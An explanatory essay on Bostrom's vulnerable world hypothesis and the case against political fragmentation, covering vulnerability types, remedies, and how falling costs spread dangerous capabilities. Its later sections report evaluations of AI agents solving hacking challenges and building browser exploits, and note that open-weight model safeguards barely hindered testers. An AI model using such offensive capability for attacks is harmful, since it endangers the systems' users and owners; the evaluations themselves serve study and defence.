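# The vulnerable world argument against political fragmentation

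## What the vulnerable world argument claims

The vulnerable world argument concerns technologies that would let one person, or a handful of people, cause destruction on the scale of a world war or worse. The conclusion is that if such technologies are coming, a politically fragmented world cannot protect itself. The world today is fragmented in this sense, since it is divided into many jurisdictions, each free to set and enforce its own rules, and any government may decline to police its own territory closely enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019.

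The worry predates the paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups", because using them would require knowledge but not rare materials or large facilities. The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in his book *Our Final Century*, reviewed in The Spectator (2003).

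### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one.

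The supposition is less odd than it sounds, because energy is not what makes bombs expensive. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger at once and tries to contain it.

The imagined Szilard first tries to keep his idea secret by asking the colleagues most likely to hit on it to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, which would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could reach an insight that once took a genius.

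Suppose next that Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away, so it closes university departments and dismisses physicists without saying why. The dismissed physicists discuss what the reason might be. Some work it out, and some of those tell friends to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is a mistake publishes the secret. Bostrom adds that when many people can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. Even if no American talked, scientists in other countries would discover the effect themselves. Political fragmentation first matters here, because an American ban does not bind them.

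The remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients. Governments might find the will to do this after a few cities are destroyed, but no civilization can do without metal. They could ban glass, but pieces of it would remain in the landscape for a long time, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people leave the cities, stop using electricity and glass, and live under authorities who raid private homes and execute people on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. The survivors remember how it was done, so the danger returns once they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

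The story shows that the actual outcome depended on a fact about fissile material that nobody chose or knew beforehand, though its physics is invented and so it is no evidence about any real technology. Nine states now have nuclear weapons and, so far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, but he thinks humanity was lucky that bombs are hard to make.

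### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

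Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Civilization could therefore survive even if the hypothesis is true. A period of vulnerability can also end if somebody finds an affordable defence.

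The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** Preventive policing means monitoring and intercepting people before they carry out a prohibited act. No state today can make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** Global governance means any reliable means of making states cooperate where vital interests are at stake, whether by treaty, institution or a dominant power.
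- **Diverse motives.** People and states want the usual range of things, such as money, power and comfort. A small fraction, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom also uses it to mean that states cannot fully prevent serious crimes within their borders. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. They can tolerate this because a murderer usually kills very few people, but they could not if a single murderer could kill everyone in a city.

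Bostrom also defines devastation as an event that kills 15 per cent of humanity or does as much harm, or one that cuts world GDP by more than half for longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction. He wants a level of harm at which people who distrust surveillance, or who value living in a sovereign state, could reasonably drop their objections if there were no other way to prevent it.

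### The case against fragmentation, in steps

Bostrom's paper contains every step of the argument against fragmentation, though he doesn't use that word or set the steps out as a numbered argument. It helps to separate them because a critic of one step may well accept the others.

1. Some technology will become so cheap and easy to use that individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction with it.
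2. Among the many people then capable of using it, some will.
3. Only near-perfect prevention will avert devastation.
4. A single state that does not take part defeats prevention for everyone.
5. So independent jurisdictions must lose the freedom to opt out.

The first premise is a forecast about technology in general, and the urn metaphor makes it look more inevitable than it may be. If the draws continue and the urn holds a black ball, somebody will eventually draw it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that a random draw is a poor model of engineering, where each new device develops from related ones. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies, locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly concedes the point about the metaphor and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour.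 But he doubts that people could stop drawing altogether, or that they could bear the consequences if they did.

Bostrom bases the second premise on the size and variety of the human population. Given enough people, he argues, some will have a motive for mass destruction, such as ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide, but he cites no measurement for the rate. Ćirković adds that the residual's membership can change. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of its members, in which case intrusive policing could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. This is also conjecture, since his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body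 Problem*.

The third premise depends on ruling out gentler measures. Bostrom argues that censorship does not prevent rediscovery, that controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass, and that the threat of punishment does not stop someone who accepts being caught. That leaves watching people closely enough to intercept them. He illustrates how far this might go with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitoring device. He rejects the gentler measures only as *general* solutions, ones that would work whatever the black ball turned out to be. Any of them might work quite well against a particular technology, and he recommends several for biotechnology.

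The fourth premise extends the argument from policing to world order. Bostrom's example is a biological technology so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. Every state would then have to prevent misuse with "virtually perfect reliability". Bostrom compares a state that refuses, whether because it puts personal freedom first or because its constitution protects privacy, to a "failed state" whose lack of internal control makes it a haven for pirates and terrorists. He says that other states would have grounds for complaint even if it were admirably governed in other respects. In a note on present-day laboratory security, he adds that bad actors could "shop around" for laxer rules.

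This premise is strictly true only where a single successful attack is enough to reach Bostrom's threshold. In the easy nukes story, each attacker destroys about one city. If one person in a million would attack, a hold-out country of five million people would contain about five attackers. The destruction would be horrific but far below the threshold, unless attackers from elsewhere could move there to build their bombs. The harm from one hold-out therefore depends on the damage per attack and on how freely people and weapons cross borders.

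The conclusion also needs a premise beyond the first four, which is that states can't be counted on to cooperate voluntarily. If they all did, none would have to lose the freedom to refuse. Bostrom thinks it unwise to rely on this, because negotiations can drag on for decades, and by the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind. His main precedent is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated and still achieved only limited disarmament.

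The argument supports only a power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes between states that would be devastating if left unresolved. States could still differ about everything else, but this freedom is smaller than it looks because they could no longer decide for themselves how closely to watch their own citizens.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He holds that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen both policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers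 not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He offers "no judgment" on the overall balance, and does not say that the world should adopt mass surveillance or a world government.

The argument also does not require any particular institution. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He does not recommend this, but it means that centralization, the transfer of rule-making and enforcement to one authority with power over all territories, could satisfy the argument without coming about by consent or by wholly legitimate means. A reformed United Nations is only one of the arrangements that would qualify.

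Bostrom argues that there may be no time to act once a black ball comes into view. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anybody could misuse it, the warning period might be days or even hours, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused, but he admits that such a system is "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

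### The friendly world

Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for dangerous discoveries that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost ungovernable. He calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition.

This is roughly the converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. It is deliberately not the strict negation, because Nielsen wanted a position worth holding for its own sake, with a continuum between the two. A world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's if cheap weapons were likely to kill a fifth of humanity but very unlikely to kill the rest.

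Nielsen calls the friendly-world view the "incumbent position". He thinks most people who work on technology assume it, and many have never argued for it. He says he held it himself for most of his life. It made sense while even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but he believes the science of the last hundred years should put it in doubt.

Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy even though it has not happened yet, because chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the underlying science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the magnesium ignites. It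 burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and sustain the fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, so the planet may not work as described, but the example only needs to be the sort of thing that could be true without anyone suspecting it.

Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. Inventing a cheap device that wipes everyone out could refute the friendly one, but, as Nielsen observes, even this would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable, and it would come too late to be useful. Both hypotheses cover all possible future technologies, and both depend on surroundings, since fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Nielsen still thinks that people can judge the vulnerable world more or less plausible from what they know, and he counts fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics as grounds for caution, because nobody would have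 predicted them from first principles. These examples are good evidence that destructive phenomena can exist without anyone expecting them, but weaker evidence for a recipe that is also cheap and ungovernable, since people have so far managed to live with all three.

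## Individual-level and state-level vulnerabilities and their remedies

The case against fragmentation begins with individuals and small groups, but the vulnerable world hypothesis also covers other threats. Bostrom distinguishes four ways technology could devastate civilization, which he labels Type-1, Type-2a, Type-2b and Type-0. The case against fragmentation depends most on Type-1, an individual-level vulnerability, and Type-2a, a state-level one. These two call for different remedies.

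### Type-1: destruction becomes easy

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. Easy nukes are the standard example. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still create a vulnerability.

Bostrom illustrates this with two cases that take the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall just short of a civilizational vulnerability. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-resourced terrorist organization, such as al-Qaeda in 2001, would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions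 from a single point of release. One success anywhere is enough to cause this, and he expects civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

By rough arithmetic, the two cases are far apart. If each small bomb killed 100,000 people, which is probably generous, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take 12,000 bombs, or 60,000 person-years of work. Bostrom's one-in-a-million guess implies 8,000 people, who would need seven and a half years with no arrests and no wasted effort. The economic part of his threshold might be met sooner, since people would flee the cities long before then.

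The attackers do not have to cooperate. Even if anyone could make a hydrogen bomb, one person would struggle to deliver hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people could cause much the same destruction if each bombed the nearest city.

The trade-off also limits how much risk would fall if people became less destructive. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that the number of attackers a future technology would require is unknown and could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual helps only if the required number falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the plausible range covers three to six orders, this happens in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

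### Type-2a: states have reasons to strike

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, with missile submarines the hardest to destroy. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could disable other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, or might at least have believed it would. Two governments that preferred peace could still have gone to war because each feared the other was about to attack.

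This may be fairly close to what happened. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Scholars disagree about how much luck the superpowers needed to avoid nuclear war. One estimate, based on records of near misses, puts their chance of avoiding it below 50 per cent, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that war was always very unlikely.

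There could also be incentives other than fear. A technology that made land or raw materials more valuable could make conquest profitable again. Bostrom also mentions a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

The two types differ in how common the motive is. Only a very unusual person would want to release a doomsday pathogen, so the danger comes from giving the means to a great many people. Type-2a is dangerous even with only a handful of nuclear-armed governments, because an ordinary government in that position might launch a first strike. If only one in a million such governments would do so, a handful of them would be no cause for alarm.

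### Type-2b and Type-0: small harms and honest mistakes

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the harms add up to devastation. No single actor needs to be capable of mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

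He also describes an action that saves people a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt that many people, which would fit with how little most people give to global charity. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose because people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

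Type-0 vulnerabilities involve accidents. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Published analyses put the chance of this at practically nil, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Manhattan Project physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

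An accident counts as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivals. Suppose the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance that testing the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway because they feared a German bomb. Bostrom would class this as Type-2a, since competition between states would have driven them to take the risk.

### What policing and governance can do

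| Type and example | Who acts | Why | What preventive policing does | What global governance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | Rare motives, such as nihilism or revenge | Stops attackers, if every state does it well | Makes reluctant states police |
| Type-2a: safe first strike | States and other powerful actors | Fear of attack, or hope of gain | Little directly, and may make wars worse | Bans the weapon or its use and enforces the ban |
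| Type-2b: worse global warming | Very large numbers of ordinary people | Money and convenience | Usually unnecessary, since punishment can come afterwards | Stops states from leaving the effort to others |
| Type-0: surprising strangelets | Responsible people who misjudge a risk | Expected benefits | Almost nothing | Helps only if it leads to better judgement |

Global governance matters for Type-1 only because some states may refuse to police their citizens. In Type-2a, governments hold the weapons, so their ability to control their citizens doesn't help. They need a reliable agreement, or somebody strong enough to impose one. Bostrom suggests dismantling all nuclear weapons under inspection, or leaving an arsenal with the global institution as insurance against cheating. He calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists. This is true but not very informative, because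 effective governance already includes the ability to make armed states comply, and the difficulty is in establishing it.

Changing motives is also more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities than for Type-1, because only a few governments would have to change theirs. The ability to strike first safely would be much less worrying if the rival states felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

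### When one remedy makes another problem worse

Bostrom concedes that stronger domestic control might worsen the Type-2a vulnerability. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might help keep the peace, for instance by making disarmament treaties easier to verify. But he finds it equally plausible that the overall effect of stronger domestic control would be harmful without a reliable way of settling international disputes.

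There is some historical evidence for the concession. In *Testing Clausewitz*, Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) study battle deaths in wars between states over the past five centuries. They trace a rise in the severity of wars to states' growing capacity to mobilize their populations, link the change to the mass nationalism that followed the French Revolution, and rule out population growth and weapons technology as explanations. This supports the idea that more capable states fight bigger wars, but the capacity they describe is largely the ability to inspire loyalty. A government could have excellent surveillance and an unwilling army, so the finding does not carry over directly to preventive policing.

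Domestic control could also create a different Type-2a danger. In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. Revolt and economic collapse usually make this self-defeating today, but an automated police force and a robot workforce could remove both restraints. He adds that the same technology would often remove the motive too, because a secure and rich ruler has less to gain from killing people. He also allows that leaders with powerful surveillance might become more prone to foolish decisions, which would raise Type-0 risk.

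"More control" can mean different policies. Greatly strengthening policing inside each state, while leaving relations between states as they are, would make the world safer from lone attackers but possibly more exposed to war. Whether this would make the world safer overall depends on how likely each type of vulnerability is, which Bostrom does not estimate.

### An intermediate case: bombs from ordinary uranium

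A technology could also fall between the individual and state levels. Natural uranium is about 99 per cent uranium-238, and bomb-makers have to raise the share of the rarer uranium-235 from about 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent. This takes large, sophisticated plants, so control over enriched material is the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. That barrier would have disappeared if, contrary to the physics, somebody had discovered in 1950 that a few kilograms of ordinary uranium would explode when packed into a box of TNT.

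Governments could restrict uranium more effectively than glass and batteries. They could seize the mines and ban nuclear power, and individuals would then seldom obtain any. But North America, the former Soviet Union, China, India and parts of Africa all have large deposits, so almost any government that wanted a bomb could have one. How well each country policed its citizens would matter less than which governments allowed mining and whom they sold uranium to.

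Most of the new nuclear states would have no long-range missiles or submarines. They might smuggle a bomb into a foreign port, but they could not protect their own arsenals from attack, so the instability of the early Cold War could recur in one region after another. In a civil war, rebels might capture a bomb, and the state-level danger would then spread to small groups.

Powerful countries might respond by agreeing to a worldwide ban. They might also divide the world into a few empires, each guarding the mines in its own sphere. There would probably be fewer unsecured bombs, but the empires could still fight each other. Nobody can say with much confidence how such a history would have gone, but the case shows that reducing the number of states might lower the risk from small groups without removing the risk of a very large war.

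### What the number of states changes

More governance need not mean fewer states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern proponents of world government have generally sought gradual changes to global institutions rather than the dismantling of the system of sovereign states. Still, fragmentation depends partly on how many states there are, and the effect of that number varies with the type of vulnerability.

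In a Type-1 vulnerability, redrawing borders changes how many governments must all police well, but it does not by itself change how many people want to destroy civilization. If 200 states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of policing well, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 13 per cent. With 20 states, it would be about 82 per cent. But real governments copy and pressure each other, so their choices are not independent. Small states also contain fewer potential attackers, and when the government of a merged state fails, it fails over a larger territory.

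For Type-2a vulnerabilities, the number of states is a poor guide to danger. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could fight, whereas the Cold War was dominated by one pair, which had about 70,000 warheads at its peak in 1986. Going from many powers to two could therefore increase the danger. A single world state would eliminate war between states by definition, but civil war would still be possible.

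Whether civil war would be an improvement on war between states is partly an empirical question. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) use data on how fighting developed within conflicts between 1946 and 2008. They find that large wars mostly become large by escalating, and that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they are very large. This is mildly encouraging for a unified world. But a civil war within a world state might divide a nuclear arsenal between the two sides, and the post-war record offers little guidance about that.

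A single state can also contain many people able to start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that for much of the Cold War, American officers several ranks down the chain of command had authority to launch. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the country's "nuclear briefcases".

More states mean more opportunities for free-riding in Type-2b vulnerabilities, but this does not always prevent agreement. The Montreal Protocol successfully curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, while efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions have had much less effect worldwide. Both involved many states, so the number of states cannot explain the difference.

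Merging states has the least obvious benefit for Type-0 vulnerabilities. By definition, the main actors would go ahead even if they were fully coordinated, so a world authority would help only if it were more careful than they are. A more careful authority could stop an experiment everywhere, whereas a cautious state today can only refuse to take part.

### Fragility without an attacker

In *The fragile world hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim (2020) adds a fifth possibility, in which nobody draws a black ball. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. An accumulation of useful inventions could make it this fragile, because each new system depends on others.

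Manheim starts from a simple model in which a system needs all n of its components and each component fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is then 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ). With 100 components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is about 63 per cent. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, and the failure of any one of these can affect many farms at once.

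This would end in collapse only if three further conditions held. People must no longer be able to return to simpler systems. Failures must be rare enough that the systems become too complex for anyone to repair. And failures must either spread from one system to the next or share a cause. Manheim points out that moderate spending on reliability could make matters worse, since it would postpone failures until the systems were larger and more entangled.

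Manheim gives real examples of hidden dependence. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. A paint shortage is far less serious than the collapse of civilization, though, and Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. He also says that the hypothesis would fail if new technologies favoured robustness in all critical systems, or if society became rich enough to afford ample spare capacity. His examples make it believable that fragility is growing, but they are much weaker evidence that collapse is inevitable.

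Neither preventive policing nor changing people's motives would help against this danger, because there is nobody to intercept. Manheim thinks restricting technology and strengthening global governance plausibly would. Resilience is a public good. A company can lose no more than its own existence, so it spends too little on preventing failures that would hurt everyone else. A world authority could require more backup capacity, but it might also put the whole world on the same systems. Manheim observes that ecosystems are resilient partly because different species can do the same job, whereas the backup for a machine is usually another machine of the same kind. By that reasoning, separate jurisdictions with different systems could provide some protection, as long as they don't all depend on the same factory.

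## How a dangerous capability becomes cheap

The case against fragmentation begins with a forecast that mass destruction will become easy. But an attacker faces several obstacles, and greatly reducing one of them may leave an attack almost as hard as before.

### Six costs

An attacker needs knowledge, which a person can get by reading or asking, and skill, which comes only from doing the work, usually after many failures. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and many hours of labour. Finally, the attacker needs concealment, which means avoiding getting caught before the attack. Each extra purchase or accomplice makes concealment harder.

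Some requirements for building a nuclear weapon are much easier to meet than others. The energy is cheap, and anyone can read the basic physics in a textbook. The main barrier is fissile material, and better explanations of the physics would not make it easier to get.

If money can buy every step, the arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. Suppose one step makes up a share p of the total cost, and the price of that step falls by a factor of s. The total then falls by a factor of

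1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If knowledge makes up 10 per cent of the cost of a $1 million project, making knowledge free lowers the total to $900,000. If skill makes up 80 per cent, making skill ten times cheaper lowers the total to $280,000. Making skill free would save only another $80,000, because the other costs would still be $200,000.

Money cannot always make up for a missing material or skill. A lone person could not buy enriched uranium with any sum they are likely to have. Someone who is clumsy in a laboratory could hire a technician, but the technician might call the police. The hardest remaining step holds such a person back, however cheap the other steps become. A long series of price falls may therefore have no visible effect until the last obstacle is removed, when many people gain the capability at about the same time.

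Something like this has happened with hacking. RAND, an American research organization, gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to attempt "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared computer system to retrieve hidden text. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Hardly anyone solved the harder challenges, even among participants with some cybersecurity background. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, on the same challenges, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

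The chatbots had made a good deal of expert knowledge very easy to get, but the participants still had to do the work. The agent supplied skill and labour as well. It also ran on newer models than the chatbots did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having an agent from that of having a better model.

Breaking into a system takes more than one kind of expertise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it, so finding weaknesses cheaply would achieve little on its own. Anthropic reports that scarce expertise used to be the main bottleneck in turning published security fixes into exploits, and that this bottleneck has largely gone. Its model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser without human help. Anthropic was testing its own product,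 but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from an outside test in October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the strongest actors as well as the weakest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this works for the cost of training an AI model. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing:

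p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve the first function and better algorithms improve the second. As they improve, more people can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. Any given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Small developers gain capabilities the leaders already had, while the leaders reach new capabilities first.

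Their main illustration is an image classifier that scores 93 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 73 per cent a year. Over time, chips for machine learning doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, these two underlying trends imply almost the same fall, about 72 per cent a year. The language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 68 per cent a year.

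Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and that nobody can use a model they haven't trained themselves. The table shows how long it would take before different actors could afford to train such a model if training costs fell at the ImageNet rate or at a much slower one.

| Actor | Budget | Wait if the cost falls 73% a year | Wait if the cost falls 30% a year |
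|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $100 million | None | None |
| Medium-sized company | $1 million | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| Individual | $5,000 | 7.5 years | 28 years |

The ranking of the actors never changes, but the individual can afford the capability two decades sooner if its cost falls at the faster rate. By then, the leader's $100 million buys about as much as $2 trillion would have bought at the start.

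Whether the leader's advantage protects anyone depends on the kind of harm. A company with the best model might find and fix flaws in software before people with weaker models can exploit them. But having a better model would not in itself make a disease less deadly, and Pilz and colleagues concede that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Handwritten-digit recognition passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else could catch up.

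The vulnerable world argument depends only on the access effect. The performance effect influences how much warning there is, because leading developers will usually reach a dangerous capability before others can afford it. This interval, called an adaptation buffer, gives people time to build defences before the capability becomes widely available. It lengthens when the leading developers' budgets rise. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, so the leaders reached new capabilities sooner than cheaper computing alone would have allowed, without others gaining access any sooner.

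### Models that anyone can download

The wait of seven and a half years applies to individuals who train their own models, and hardly any need to. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. A thief could also steal the weights. In either case, anyone with a copy pays only to run it, because the developer has already paid for the training.

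The most capable of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Public benchmarks may understate the lag, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

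For hacking, the best evidence comes from private tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched one released five months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

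The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The gap may not be closing steadily. In October 2026, the newer GLM-5.3 was an estimated six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't establish that the gap has widened.

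All these estimates are far shorter than the wait in the worked example. The practical difference is greater still because nobody can recall a published model, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and tighten its safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards of the recent open-weight models hardly hindered its testing. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

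### What the hacking tests measure

AISI measures the progress of the most advanced AI models by the length of the self-contained hacking tasks they can complete. It estimates each task's length as the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. To keep the results comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

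In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 this estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Time horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, though AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

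The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence from long tasks is weaker, because only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more and few experts have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the set is too easy to give the newest models a reliable time horizon. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the broader software tasks of METR, a research non-profit.

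Isolated exercises also don't test whether a model can combine many steps into an attack. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

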